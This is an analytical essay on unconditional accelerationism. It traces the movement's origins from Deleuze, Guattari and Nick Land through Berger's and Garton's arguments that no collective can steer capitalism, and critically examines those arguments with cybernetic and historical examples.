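# Unconditional accelerationism: the premise that all human relations are power relations, and the charge that it ignores catastrophic risk

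## What accelerationism is and how the unconditional version arose

Accelerationism is a family of views about capitalism and technology. Its adherents hold either that people should intensify the ways capitalism and technology transform society, or that nobody can stop them. Unconditional accelerationism, usually shortened to u/acc, is the version that a small circle of bloggers worked out between 2016 and 2018. They argued that capitalism and technology form a self-reinforcing process that no collective, whether a state, party or movement, can steer. They also declined to set human welfare, or any political goal, as a condition on that process.

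U/acc is often linked with the argument that all human relations are power relations, so power will end only when humanity gives way to something else. Edmund Berger, whose March 2017 essay did much to define u/acc, does not make this argument. Critics also charge that u/acc ignores existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war or financial crash from which people eventually recover is not an existential risk, however many people it harms.

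### "Accelerate the process"

The passage accelerationists return to most comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They ask which path is revolutionary, if any is. One option is for a country to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin was then advising Third World countries to do, but Deleuze and Guattari see this as a revival of fascist economics. The other is to go further into the movement of the market, which they write has perhaps not yet gone far enough. They close with a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process", and add that "we haven't seen anything yet". The British philosopher Nick Land reprints the passage in full in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) and observes that all later accelerationist discussion repeats it.

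Accelerationists rely heavily on this passage, but it is tentative and consists mostly of questions and statements qualified by "perhaps". Nietzsche was writing about the levelling of European man, which he thought should be hastened, and was not proposing a theory of markets. Deleuze and Guattari also do not say in the passage who is to do the accelerating, and this omission later mattered a good deal.

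They proposed to take further what they called deterritorialization, the loosening of fixed social forms. In many towns, for example, custom once kept the shops shut on Sundays and reserved the day for church and family. When traders win the right to open, Sunday slowly becomes a day like any other and people lose the habits tied to it, even if nobody intended that.

Land explains the idea through feedback. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within a narrow band by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. This is negative feedback, in which each change triggers a correction. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and feeds it back to be amplified again, until it becomes a howl. Land compares stable institutions to the thermostat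 and capitalism left to itself to the microphone and loudspeaker. In his account, commerce and industry stimulate each other in a circuit that has no purpose beyond its own growth.

He offers this as a schema, without measurements. He also does not discuss a limit of the comparison. A howling loudspeaker settles at the loudest sound its amplifier can produce, but the analogy cannot show whether an economy has a similar ceiling.

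Land considers Karl Marx a forerunner of accelerationism. In an 1848 speech, Marx supported free trade because it broke up old nationalities and drove the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme. He wanted to speed up this process to bring revolution closer, and Deleuze and Guattari still spoke of a revolutionary path. Accelerationists have spent much of their history arguing over whether to keep that purpose, and unconditional accelerationism (u/acc) emerged when a group of writers abandoned it.

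According to David Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* (2015), the thinkers of the French phase, Deleuze, Guattari and their contemporary Jean-François Lyotard, were responding to the libertarian mood that followed the protests of May 1968 and had turned against the traditional socialist hope of rational planning by the state. Lyotard went furthest, writing in 1972 that capitalism would perish through excess, if it perished at all, and never of bad conscience. Two years later, in *Libidinal Economy*, he claimed that nineteenth-century workers had taken a kind of enjoyment in the exhaustion of industrial labour and in their escape from village life.

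### From Warwick to the blogs

These books also found readers in England. Land was teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick in the early 1990s, and his courses covered Nietzsche, Heidegger and current French thought. *Nowhere Fast*, on the blog Xenogothic, recounts this period and quotes Robin Mackay, an undergraduate in 1992, on how urgent and concrete Land made philosophical thinking seem. Xenogothic's author later took part in the u/acc debates.

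The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, formed at Warwick in the middle of the decade around the theorist Sadie Plant. After Plant left her post, Land became its driving force. Its members read Deleuze and Guattari alongside cyberpunk novels such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, and listened to jungle, the fast breakbeat music of the period. They published much of their work in their own magazines, mixing theory with fiction, and later took up numerology and the occult. The university eventually denied any relationship with the group. It carried on from a flat in nearby Leamington Spa until Land suffered a breakdown and dropped out of public view in the early 2000s. Several people around the group became well known for other things, including the critic Mark Fisher, the philosopher Ray Brassier and the musician Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9.

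Since 1968, left-wing parties had lost ground and many people had accepted that there was no alternative to the market, which is why the critic Benjamin Noys labelled the CCRU's outlook "Deleuzian Thatcherism". The group still claimed that the forces capitalism set loose would eventually escape its control. According to Cunningham, Land later dropped the prospect of a non-capitalist future. Brassier, whom Xenogothic quotes, describes the same shift. He says that in his early essays Land named militant feminists as a revolutionary subject that might carry the process through. Land eventually concluded that no such group existed and that all anyone could do was endorse impersonal processes.

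This position rests on antihumanism, the view that human beings neither direct history nor are the measure of value. Antihumanists hold that explanations should not start from what people intend, and that judgements should not treat what is good for people as the final standard. Land drew the extreme conclusion that capital would eventually discard humanity, but an antihumanist need not accept this or wish anybody harm.

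The next stage of accelerationism developed on blogs around 2008, after the financial crash. Banks had failed and governments had admitted that something was wrong, but no new order emerged and the left had no convincing answer. A group of bloggers, several of them Land's former students, asked why. Xenogothic's *Cute/Acc's Postmodern Princedoms* (2024) describes their aim as thinking about capitalism in itself, apart from its relation to human beings, and presents Alex Williams as the leading figure among them. Williams wanted to use Land's picture of an inhuman capitalism for ends that Land would have rejected.

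Fisher described the difference between Land and Williams at the time, in a passage that Xenogothic reproduces. For Land, he wrote, capital is the only agent that counts, while for Williams somebody has to help capital become something else. Fisher worried that if no group was both willing and able to help, the whole discussion might have no consequences. The 2013 manifesto set out to build such a group, but some years later the unconditional accelerationists gave up looking for one.

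Sources disagree about when the position got its name. Xenogothic dates the naming to 2008, while Cunningham traces it to Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), and Noys himself claims the coinage. Both dates could be right if the word circulated on blogs before it appeared in print. Noys meant the name as criticism, but the people he was criticising adopted it. An essay in the art journal e-flux quotes his definition. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. On Noys's reading, the French writers of the 1970s replied that one should crash through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. He called this an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse.

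### Left, right and unconditional

Williams and the political theorist Nick Srnicek gave accelerationism its first programme in the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* (2013). They begin with climate breakdown, the depletion of water and energy reserves, financial crisis and automation, and complain that the left has responded with local protest and nostalgia. They concede that Land saw the dynamism of capitalism more sharply than anyone, but argue that he confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast within fixed limits and restores what it dissolves, as when the governments of Thatcher and Reagan deregulated markets while preaching Victorian family values. They describe true acceleration as "navigational", a search through possibilities that capitalism closes off.

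Srnicek and Williams want to keep the infrastructure of capitalism and repurpose it. They call for economic modelling, planning, and new institutions like the Mont Pelerin Society, the network that promoted free-market ideas for decades before governments adopted them. They treat Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to manage an economy with computers and cybernetic models, as emblematic of their approach. They admit that it failed, and attribute this to the political and technical constraints of its time. They do not claim that planners can foresee exactly what will happen, but think it is enough for them to estimate the likely range of outcomes and adjust as they go.

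This is left accelerationism, or l/acc, which holds that the process should go on and that a collective should direct it towards a society after capitalism. Cunningham objected that steering a process is different from speeding it up, and that the manifesto relies on "repurposing", an old Marxist idea that has little to do with acceleration. Land argued that Srnicek and Williams's position depends on pretending that technological acceleration and capitalism are separate, and that anything able to feed acceleration consistently will turn out to be capital. His reply is weaker than it looks, because he has defined capital as whatever accelerates. That makes his conclusion true by definition, but leaves open whether a planned economy could drive technology forward.

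Right accelerationism, or r/acc, refers to the politics of Land and his followers. By Xenogothic's account, it formed in response to the manifesto, although Land's influence is much older. Its supporters want the process to produce new forms of capitalist order. By the time it formed, Land had aligned himself with neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality and whose writers want chief executives to run states. In 2013 he advised everyone else to "do nothing", on the grounds that capitalism was advancing well enough without help.

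The unconditional version came out of impatience with both camps. Its few writers published mostly on personal blogs. Berger argued from feedback and rising complexity in Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). Vincent Garton, whom Xenogothic credits with leading the revival, attacked the assumption that human agency is the measure of the world. In *Fragment on the Event of “Unconditional Acceleration”* (April 2018), the blogger Xenogothic asked who "we" refers to in the famous 1972 passage, and suggested that readers had assigned far too much agency to that pronoun. On this reading, Deleuze and Guattari were inviting people to enter a process that was already running and that nobody would ever control.

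Land noticed them quickly. By his 2017 introduction, he thought the left version had dissolved back into ordinary socialist politics, and he wrote that the torch had passed to a new generation of "brilliant young thinkers" who belonged to neither camp. He had an interest in praising them, since they had returned accelerationism to something close to his own starting point. They returned only some of the praise. Garton accused the right of drawing up forms of government with "bureaucratic pedantry" in the hope of containing the explosion it claimed to welcome.

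"Unconditional" means that the process need not reach a particular destination, such as socialism or a patchwork of company-states, to deserve support. The term also rules out anyone steering the process. Berger describes u/acc as opposed to *collective* means of intervention, and thinks that plans of the left and the right alike will fail in the long run. Finally, the term rules out human benefit as a test. Garton explicitly rejects a "Yudkowskian concern with control and evaluation", a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer known for his warnings that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Garton complained that right accelerationists still shared this concern.

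U/acc writers do not make human survival a condition of acceleration, though this does not mean they think extinction good or unlikely. One of the first commenters on Berger's essay saw the problem with this and said he preferred his accelerations "conditioned by basic human interests". He argued that if nobody tries to guide the process openly, either some group will guide it in secret or the unintended consequences may include massive suffering.

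Unconditional accelerationism does not exclude all action. The u/acc writers used the term antipraxis for their rejection of collective programmes to direct history, but many readers took it to mean doing nothing. In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020), Xenogothic complained that the confusion with Land's "do nothing" was still common three years on. Berger had already written that u/acc is hardly against praxis in the broad sense of acting in the world.

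### Two confusions about the word

Fisher wrote in a 2013 essay that accelerationists want to speed up the desires and processes that capitalism produces and cannot contain, and have no interest in its cruelties as such. Many people instead know accelerationism as the belief that capitalism should get worse until it collapses, which is how the journalist Malcolm Harris described it in a 2014 review of *#Accelerate*, an anthology of accelerationist texts. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale replied that nobody had ever held such a position. Xenogothic has good reason to agree with Wolfendale, citing both Fisher's essay and Deleuze and Guattari, who wrote that social systems habitually feed on their own contradictions and crises, which leaves little point in aggravating them.

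The correction is right about Land, Srnicek and Williams, and the u/acc writers. Land likes capitalism and does not expect it to fail. Srnicek and Williams want to save its machinery. Berger does expect large institutions to break apart, but he describes this as already under way and never suggests making people poorer to speed it up. But "nobody" is too strong, and the slogan, though a poor summary of the movement, has some basis. Marx's vote for free trade partly fits it, and both Noys and Cunningham read the French writers of the 1970s as hoping to push capitalism to the point of collapse.

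The other confusion, with the far-right use of the word, has had worse consequences. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and injuring 40. He had posted a manifesto that urged white supremacists to adopt tactics of "destabilisation and accelerationism". Xenogothic points out that the word occurs only once in the manifesto's 87 pages, but reporters focused on it, and other far-right groups in the United States and Europe turned out to be already using it. These groups use it to mean worsening social conflict through violence, in the hope of a race war or the fall of the government, followed by a white-dominated order.

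The gunman's aims conflict with those of Land and Garton. He wanted to preserve a race that he believed to be pure, while Land looks forward to the dissolution of every existing human type and Garton dismissed the "nostrums of race and nation". But the shared name may not be a coincidence. Land has promoted what he and others present as a science of racial difference, has kept company with the far right online, and did not openly condemn the massacre when he replied to a *Vox* reporter afterwards. Xenogothic, who is defending a movement and has every reason to keep the two uses of the name apart, calls that silence cowardly and says it helped the association to stick. None of this bears on the argument of the u/acc writers, who had no programme that violence could serve, but the association ended their scene. Xenogothic recalls that accelerationist discussion online seemed to stop in 2019.

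### After the movement

Some of the people involved in u/acc moved on to gentler work. Amy Ireland and Maya B. Kronic published *Cute Accelerationism* in 2024, and Xenogothic presents it as a continuation of u/acc that keeps the idea of letting go but replaces the gloom with play.

Noys was less kind in the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, his critical study of 2014, which he published in November 2025 under the title *The Corpse of Accelerationism*. He compares the movement to Italian Futurism, an avant-garde that celebrated speed and exhausted itself. In his account, fewer and fewer people claim the name in debate, and what remains of the left version has become sober and restrained. He finds the word still in use only among far-right attackers and in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a recent movement in the technology business that urges rapid progress in artificial intelligence.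 He takes both as evidence that the right-wing version has proved much more durable.

Noys argues that accelerationists never thought critically about technology. In his view, they inverted the fear of it found in parts of the left, treating machines as a mythical force and neglecting the old question of who controls them. Noys has been the movement's chief opponent since he named it, so one would expect him to find it dead. He also criticizes himself for underrating Nietzsche's influence on the accelerationists and for relying too much on will and choice in his own politics. But he defines accelerationism in the preface as aiming to break through to a future after capitalism, which is the left's version, and he does not discuss unconditional accelerationism, which had no such aim.

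## The founding texts: why no one can steer the process

Edmund Berger wrote his March 2017 essay on Synthetic Zero to answer a complaint from the left that u/acc "lacks praxis", meaning that it gives nobody anything to do. His critics wanted a mass movement that would direct history. Berger replied that no such movement could succeed for long, citing feedback, complexity and the limits of control.

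### From Marx's circuit to a society without a controller

Berger begins with Marx's formula for capital, M–C–M′. A merchant spends money (M) on a commodity (C) and sells it for more money (M′). If she buys cloth for £100 and sells it for £110, she can buy £110 worth of cloth next time and sell it for £121. Each gain makes the next one larger, so Berger reads the formula as positive feedback. Marx called it the general formula of capital, and Berger also calls it the general formula of modernity.

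He then traces the loop beyond the market. New production in one place creates trade with another, and the trade enlarges the market. Better machines lower prices, lower prices bring in more buyers, and the extra sales pay for better machines. People and money move to where the work is, and this begins to break up the customs and governments that relied on them staying put. Berger thinks these loops drive one another and together push society towards an unnamed "something" that any system of control would have to cope with.

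Berger needs something besides feedback to show that nobody can steer the process, because self-reinforcing processes can be quite easy to steer early, even if they are hard to steer late. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who spent much of his career studying positive feedback in markets, used the example of home video. VHS and Betamax recorders started with similar market shares. A small lead for VHS encouraged shops to stock more VHS tapes, which encouraged more people to buy VHS recorders, until Betamax had almost disappeared. A push in 1977 might have changed the outcome, although the same push would have achieved nothing in 1987.

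Berger draws on the work of Yaneer Bar-Yam, the founder of the New England Complex Systems Institute. Bar-Yam describes most of human civilization as a "control hierarchy", in which all coordination passes through a chain of command. Two departments of a firm, for example, can coordinate only through the manager above them both. This works as long as the manager can take in everything that needs deciding. When the work becomes more varied, the manager becomes a bottleneck, and people start to deal with each other directly, in networks. Berger expects positive feedback to keep adding complexity until no controller can keep up.

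Bar-Yam's point is about hierarchies, but Berger stretches it to cover every kind of collective action. In *Complexity Rising*, the article Berger cites, Bar-Yam is more optimistic. He compares civilization to an organism whose complex behaviour protects the people in it and should let it respond to complex demands. On that view, a network can manage things that a single leader cannot, and rising complexity is no reason to expect collective action to end.

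Berger also borrows Bar-Yam's suggestion that complex organisations should give each supervisor fewer people to supervise, and concludes that size is becoming a liability. This does not follow, because a firm can adopt the suggestion by adding supervisors, without shrinking. A firm with 1,000 workers and ten people to each supervisor needs 111 supervisors across all levels. With five people to each, it needs about 250.

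### What a controller needs to know

Left accelerationists would object that they want flexible, decentralized planning, not a rigid hierarchy. Berger thinks this fails too, because any planner must be able to see what they are planning. He calls this "legibility", a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* collects cases of officials simplifying a place to administer it. German foresters, for instance, replaced mixed woodland with even rows of spruce so they could count the timber. The first planting did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil healthy.

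Berger adds Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge in an economy is scattered among millions of people, who could never pass all of it to a planner. He also cites the anarchist writer Kevin Carson, who applies this argument to large corporations, where an executive may know as little about the shop floor as a government planner would.

These are good warnings for anyone who wants to plan a whole economy. But Berger demands a lot when he writes that planners must be able to "tabulate and command every potential variable". A controller needs enough information and enough possible responses to achieve a particular result. A thermostat measures one number and has two settings, and it keeps a room warm without tracking the movement of the air. To cap sulphur emissions from power stations, a government would have to measure what comes out of the chimneys, but it could leave most of the economy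 unmeasured.

### A hundred homeostats

Berger's case includes an example from early cybernetics, the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s as a model of how a brain adapts. It consisted of electrical units wired together so that a change in one disturbed the others. Whenever a unit's needle drifted out of range, a switch moved that unit to another of its 25 settings. The machine came to rest once every needle stayed in range at the same time.

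Berger quotes the historian of science Andrew Pickering, who says that four fully connected homeostats could settle in a couple of seconds, while a hundred were estimated to need orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. Pickering concludes that the only way to stabilise such a system is to reduce its variety, with either fewer participants or fewer connections among them. Berger applies this to politics, arguing that people who try to agree on a common direction keep making proposals and counter-proposals, and each change unsettles somebody else.

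Four units with 25 settings each have 25⁴, or 390,625, joint states. A hundred such units have 25¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³⁹. A computer testing a billion of these states every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ by now.

These totals overstate the difficulty, since the machine has to find only one stable state and there may be many. Four units stabilise in a couple of seconds, after trying only a tiny fraction of their 390,625 combinations, so a fair share of the combinations must be stable. If one in twenty is, and each further group of four units makes stable combinations twenty times rarer, a hundred units would have one stable combination in about 3 × 10³². At ten trials a second, the search would still take some 80 trillion times the age of the universe, so Pickering's conclusion holds even under this much more favourable assumption.

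This does not hold if the units are wired differently. The search grows so large because every unit disturbs every other and all of them must settle together. Pickering remarks that even if 99 units found a way to settle, the hundredth would probably set them spinning again.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby used a row of spinning wheels to compare systems that have to succeed everywhere at once with systems that keep their partial successes. The comparison also works with the homeostat's numbers. Someone would then have a hundred wheels with 25 letters on each and want every wheel to stop at A.

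| Rule for spinning | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Spin all the wheels, and start again unless every one shows A | about 6 × 10¹³⁹ rounds |
| Spin one wheel until it shows A, then go on to the next | 2,500 spins |
| Spin all the wheels, hold each A, and respin the rest | about 130 rounds |

The wheels and the target are the same in each row. Only the rule about keeping partial successes changes, and it determines whether the task is impossible or takes an afternoon. Ashby inferred that a brain able to learn within a lifetime cannot be fully connected, and that most of its parts must not affect most of the others most of the time.

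The economist Herbert Simon made a similar argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the telephone rings they have to put their work down and any unfinished assembly falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts and then joins the blocks. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus completes only about one attempt in 23,000. Simon reckoned that Tempus would need some 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

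Simon called systems built like Hora's watches "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts affect each other strongly within a group but only weakly across groups. If someone rewired Ashby's hundred units as 25 separate groups of four, each group could settle in a couple of seconds, and all of them would be at rest in about a minute even if they settled one after another. Weak links between the groups would cause some further disturbance, but the units would need far less searching than in the original arrangement.

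Societies have much of this structure. Households, firms, courts and towns settle most of their business without waiting for everyone else, and what they settle usually lasts. A town that repairs its water supply keeps it even if the next town fails to repair its own. But money can connect places that seem unrelated. In 2007 several small municipalities in northern Norway lost much of their savings on complicated American securities.

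Berger could reply that positive feedback removes the barriers between groups, so that society resembles the fully connected machine a little more each year. This is his best defence, and it may be partly true, but he does not try to measure the change, though it could be measured. Societies also create new barriers. After the financial crash, Britain made its largest banks separate their high-street business from their trading arms in an attempt to make the banking system more decomposable.

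Berger concedes that a movement could lower complexity if it were willing to restrict how people, goods and money move, hold up technological development, and limit what people can make and do with tools. He thinks this is unlikely, and notes the irony that a collective project for human intelligence would have to suppress individual thinking. His doubt is a forecast about what people will tolerate, and it doesn't prove that they can't lower complexity. He may also exaggerate how much freedom would be lost, since removing one choice can create many others. For example, requiring all drivers in a country to keep to the same side of the road lets them go almost anywhere.

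### The shrinking time to decide

Nick Land gives another reason to think steering will fail, one that does not depend on how densely society is connected. In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, carried by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017), he argues that the time available for thinking is shrinking, while people assume they still have as much time to think a problem through as they once did.

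If a ministry takes five years to write a rule for a product that changes every two, the rule will apply to a version that is no longer sold. This would happen even if the officials were intelligent and honest and the product were simple, which makes Land's argument harder to dismiss than the one based on the homeostat.

People can partly get round the problem by deciding in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, so nobody has to convene a meeting while prices collapse. But this works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. When a danger is new, people have to identify it before they can write a rule for it, and Land's point applies in full.

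### Where Berger thinks action is still possible

Berger writes that as large organisations lose control, the ability to navigate passes down to smaller firms, markets and finally individuals. He names agorism, the libertarian strategy of trading on black and grey markets to starve the state, and "exit", which means leaving an institution instead of trying to reform it. He also expects a politics built on encryption to develop later.

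Berger expects complexity to break big institutions into small ones, but he does not explain why the small ones should stay small. One reader, who described his leanings as Proudhonian, after the nineteenth-century anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, asked in the comments whether creative destruction might rebuild a large organism out of many small exchanges without anyone planning it. Markets do this fairly often. Amazon, for example, opened in 1995 as an online bookshop and became one of the largest companies in the world without a central planner.

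### Garton on the state and catastrophe

Vincent Garton, then a doctoral student in political theory at Cambridge, approached the problem through the history of the state. Berger thinks rulers lack the capacity to control a complex society. Garton (2017) argued in *Leviathan Rots* that the effort to keep control makes a state monstrous.

Garton writes about Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War and published *Leviathan* in 1651. Hobbes thought that people escape a war of all against all by agreeing to obey a sovereign. But a prophet who claims that God speaks through him can claim a higher authority than the sovereign's. Hobbes called such people enthusiasts, and Garton thinks fear of them explains why almost half the book deals with scripture, demons and miracles. A state that tries to survive every emergency has to control what people believe. The harder its opponents press,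 the more it behaves like a sect itself, dividing people into the faithful and the wicked. Garton calls the state a "demonic machine".

Sects also turn into states. After a prophet dies, his followers acquire officials and rules, as the early Christians did. Revolutionaries take power in the name of the people, decide that the people want the wrong things, and set out to re-educate them. Garton's examples are the Montagnards of the French Revolution and the Leninists.

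He is just as critical of the right's favourite remedy, the "patchwork" proposed by the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin, in which tens of thousands of tiny sovereign countries would compete. Garton objects that competition among small states has tended to produce large ones, as when the Qin empire grew out of the warring Chinese kingdoms and Alexander's empire out of the Greek cities.

Garton hopes instead that the state as a form will decay, and here he introduces the idea of catastrophe. He traces the general modern sense of the word to a 1654 pamphlet, *The Grand Catastrophe*. Its author was a Fifth Monarchist, one of a sect who expected Christ's kingdom to arrive soon, and he used the word for God's decision to change the government of England. For Hobbes, catastrophe of this kind lies outside the state, which exists to hold it off.

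Garton sides with Nietzsche, who thought that conquerors founded states by force. On this account, war has been part of the state from the beginning, and the state is not separate from the catastrophe it tries to avoid. Garton welcomes the collapse of a political order. A person can do so without wishing for the end of humanity, but the collapse of a state might kill a great many people, and Garton does not consider how many.

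Garton's historical evidence is weaker than his reading of Hobbes. He cites the historian Sanjay Subrahmanyam, who observed that migrating elites helped to form many early modern Asian states, and Peter Turchin, who explains empires as the product of an arms race between nomads and settled peoples. Both explain how states begin, which tells us little about whether they are now ending. Turchin is an especially awkward source, because Garton also cites him to support the claim that competing states tend to grow. If war produced states in the past, a state that dissolves into war will probably be replaced by another.

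Garton also assumes that the worst emergency reveals what a state really is, but the powers a state gains in an emergency can be temporary. Britain took control of prices, jobs and food during the Second World War, then scrapped identity cards in 1952 and ended rationing in 1954.

### "Let go"

In *Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis*, Garton attacks the question that Lenin made famous, "What is to be done?" He thinks accelerationists went wrong as soon as they tried to answer it. *Anty-polityka i Zewnętrze* ("Anti-politics and the Outside"), a Polish study of the movement by Wielgosz (2024), gives the text's publication date as 12 June 2017.

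Some radicals have answered Lenin's question by saying that things must get worse before they get better. Garton finds this idea old and uninteresting, and notes that people called it catastrophism a hundred years ago. In passages that Neon Vagabond reproduces, he accuses Srnicek and Williams of leaving out the part where things get worse and promising that everything will improve once the right people gain practical control. He calls them "managerialists". He calls "do nothing" the most tedious answer of all.

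In each case he rejects the humanism behind the question. One of his complaints about humanism is that it reduces the world to power relations among humans, so he would have been unlikely to base accelerationism on them.

Garton's own two replies, which Neon Vagabond also preserves, are "Do what thou wilt", the motto of the occultist Aleister Crowley, and "Let go". He believes the world will "route around our decisions". People may pursue whatever they find good or interesting, as long as they understand that their work will mainly serve ends other than their own.

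Suppose a programmer writes an encryption tool because she cares about privacy. Banks, drug dealers and several governments adopt it, and within a few years it helps run businesses she has never heard of. Garton would say she was free all along, because it was never her job to make history turn out well. He thinks people who propose to save humanity are absurd and deserve to be laughed at.

This has some merit as advice for an exhausted activist, but as an argument about what people can achieve, it moves too quickly from a modest claim to a large one. A decision can have unforeseen results and still produce the expected ones. The programmer's work had effects she did not intend, but it also gave a great many people the privacy she wanted them to have.

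Garton relies on scale to close this gap, invoking the horrors of capital accumulation and the contemptuous silence of the stars. But a water-treatment plant matters a great deal to the town it supplies, even though it makes no difference to the stars.

### Colquhoun's version

Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, tried to make antipraxis more usable. In a 2019 primer, Colquhoun had compared demanding an accelerationist praxis to demanding a praxis of gravity. A person could jump up and down, but would only get tired. Colquhoun added the necessary qualification that capitalism is less fixed than gravity. The comparison also undermines Colquhoun's point, because engineers who understand gravity can build bridges even though nobody can repeal it.

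In September 2020 Colquhoun defined antipraxis as de-institutionalised practice. Because praxis in Marxist-Leninist usage is action with a theory behind it and a party to organise it, Colquhoun describes it as institutionalised practice. The idea comes from an essay by Gilles Deleuze on instincts and institutions, which defines an institution as an organised means of satisfying some tendency, as marriage is for sexual desire.

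Over the last century people found many other ways to live and sleep together, and marriage had to adapt to them. Colquhoun finds no programme behind this change that the left could copy. Colquhoun concludes that people should follow their instincts, let institutions adjust, and leave room for capitalism to turn into something else. People may go on working through parties and campaigns, but these operate at a smaller scale and over a shorter time.

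This differs sharply from Land's "do nothing", since Colquhoun wants people to act without waiting for an institution to tell them how. Colquhoun also keeps some distance from Garton, reading his essay as a reaction against Srnicek and Williams and suggesting that accelerationists have told the story of those two in their absence. Garton dwells on how little human action matters, whereas Colquhoun wants to keep believing in it despite an indifferent economy.

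The example of marriage supports Colquhoun's argument less than it seems to. Desire came before legal reform, but Parliament still had to change the law. In England and Wales, sex between men was a crime in all circumstances until 1967, when Parliament acted after years of organised campaigning. The example of the financial crash has a similar problem. Colquhoun says that voters had no real choice because politicians of any party would have rescued the banks, but this is also evidence that governments could step in and change what happened next.

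By the time Wielgosz set out the theory in 2024, antipraxis had come to include reprogramming some of capitalism's main mechanisms for left-wing ends. He insists that this differs from the left accelerationist proposal to seize those mechanisms, but admits it looks like a return to traditional left politics with a new justification. The claim that no one can steer the process becomes weaker as antipraxis includes more of ordinary politics.

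### Brassier's objection

Ray Brassier had raised the main objection in September 2010, seven years before u/acc had its founding essays, at a symposium at Goldsmiths, University of London. According to Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), this was the first public event on accelerationism. Brassier was speaking about Land, whose collected writings he had edited with Robin Mackay. He told the audience that they had to ask whether the idea of a politics of accelerationism made sense before asking whether such a politics was feasible.

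Brassier's objection depends on the difference between a tactic, which is an immediate move, and a strategy, which is the aim that a series of moves serves. Land encouraged people to join whatever dissolves the existing order and rejected any aim above the process. Brassier replied that people with tactics but no strategy end up working for someone who has both. The commenter who warned Berger about secret guidance was borrowing this argument.

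Vincent Le, who has compared Brassier with Land, explains that Brassier kept Land's use of death as a check on human self-importance. Brassier tied it to the eventual end of the solar system, which no politics can prevent. Someone can accept that humans are insignificant in the long run and still ask who benefits from what people do now.

Berger could answer that society is too complex for anybody to direct, so nobody has a workable strategy and no one can take anything over. But a company does not need to direct society to profit from it. Bitcoin, for example, began in 2009 as a way to make payments without banks, which is the sort of exit Berger had in mind. In 2024 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, began selling shares in a fund that holds it. Some people still use Bitcoin to avoid banks, but the financial industry now profits from it too.

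Garton could fairly add that having a strategy is no protection either, since the revolutionaries he describes had one and built new despotisms with it. But a stated aim at least lets members tell when someone has diverted the movement, and complain or leave. If a movement declines to have an aim, its members have nothing to compare the result with.

### From "steering fails" to "do not try"

Berger and Garton predict that attempts to steer the process will fail, and they advise people to give up collective programmes to steer it. Someone could accept the prediction without accepting the advice.

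A small chance of success can be worth paying for. A campaign that costs £1 million and has a one in a hundred chance of preventing £1 billion of damage will probably fail, but it prevents £10 million of damage on average. To rule it out just because it is unlikely to succeed, Berger would have to show that the chance is practically zero, and he says only that collective intervention will become "all but impossible". He is also talking about the long run, and an intervention that eventually fails can still be useful, as a dam can protect a town for eighty years before it gives way.

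The forecast that nobody can steer the process also counts against trying to accelerate it. Berger recommends agorism partly because he thinks it furthers the process, but if nobody can steer the process, it is hard to see why agorists should be able to further it. Garton is more consistent, since he lets people do as they please. But then he has no reason, apart from finding it funny, to discourage someone who wants to join a political party.

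Belief in the forecast can also help make it true. People who think regulation is hopeless will not spend years writing regulations, and eventually there will be few examples of regulation. It is therefore important to look at cases where people did try to regulate technology, which include both successes and failures.

A better argument for the advice is that trying to steer the process does harm. Berger thinks that effective control would mean closing borders and suppressing invention, and Garton thinks that a state fighting for its survival will destroy the society it was supposed to protect. Either could be right about a particular programme. Berger even allows that the case against collective intervention should rest partly on political values. But these are objections to what would happen to people, and anyone who raises them has begun to judge the process by its effects on them.

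## The premise that all human relations are power relations

Berger and Garton wanted people to stop trying to steer capitalism and technology because they thought the attempt would fail. In the argument from power, the reason for letting the process run is instead that power among human beings ought to end and will end only with humanity. No u/acc writer is known to have set out the whole argument. Several came close to parts of it, and readers have to piece together the rest.

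### Who comes close to saying it

In the *U/Acc Primer*, Colquhoun quotes Garton's complaint that humanism "reduces the world to the relations of power practiced by humans towards humans". This is the phrase that looks most like the premise, but anyone who based the whole case for acceleration on those relations would be making the mistake Garton describes.

The argument does not come from Land either. He calls mankind the "temporary host" of a process with no purpose but its own growth, so he cannot be recommending that process as a cure for human cruelty. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes the *Guardian* journalist Andy Beckett, who writes that accelerationists want faster technology either for humanity's benefit or because there is no alternative, and does not list abolishing power as a reason.

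The closest precursor is "Xenoeconomics", a post Alex Williams wrote some years before he and Srnicek published their manifesto. Williams later deleted his blog, but a long extract from the post survives on Neon Vagabond. Xenogothic regards Williams, not Land, as the founder of accelerationism proper, and reads u/acc as an extension of Williams's early work.

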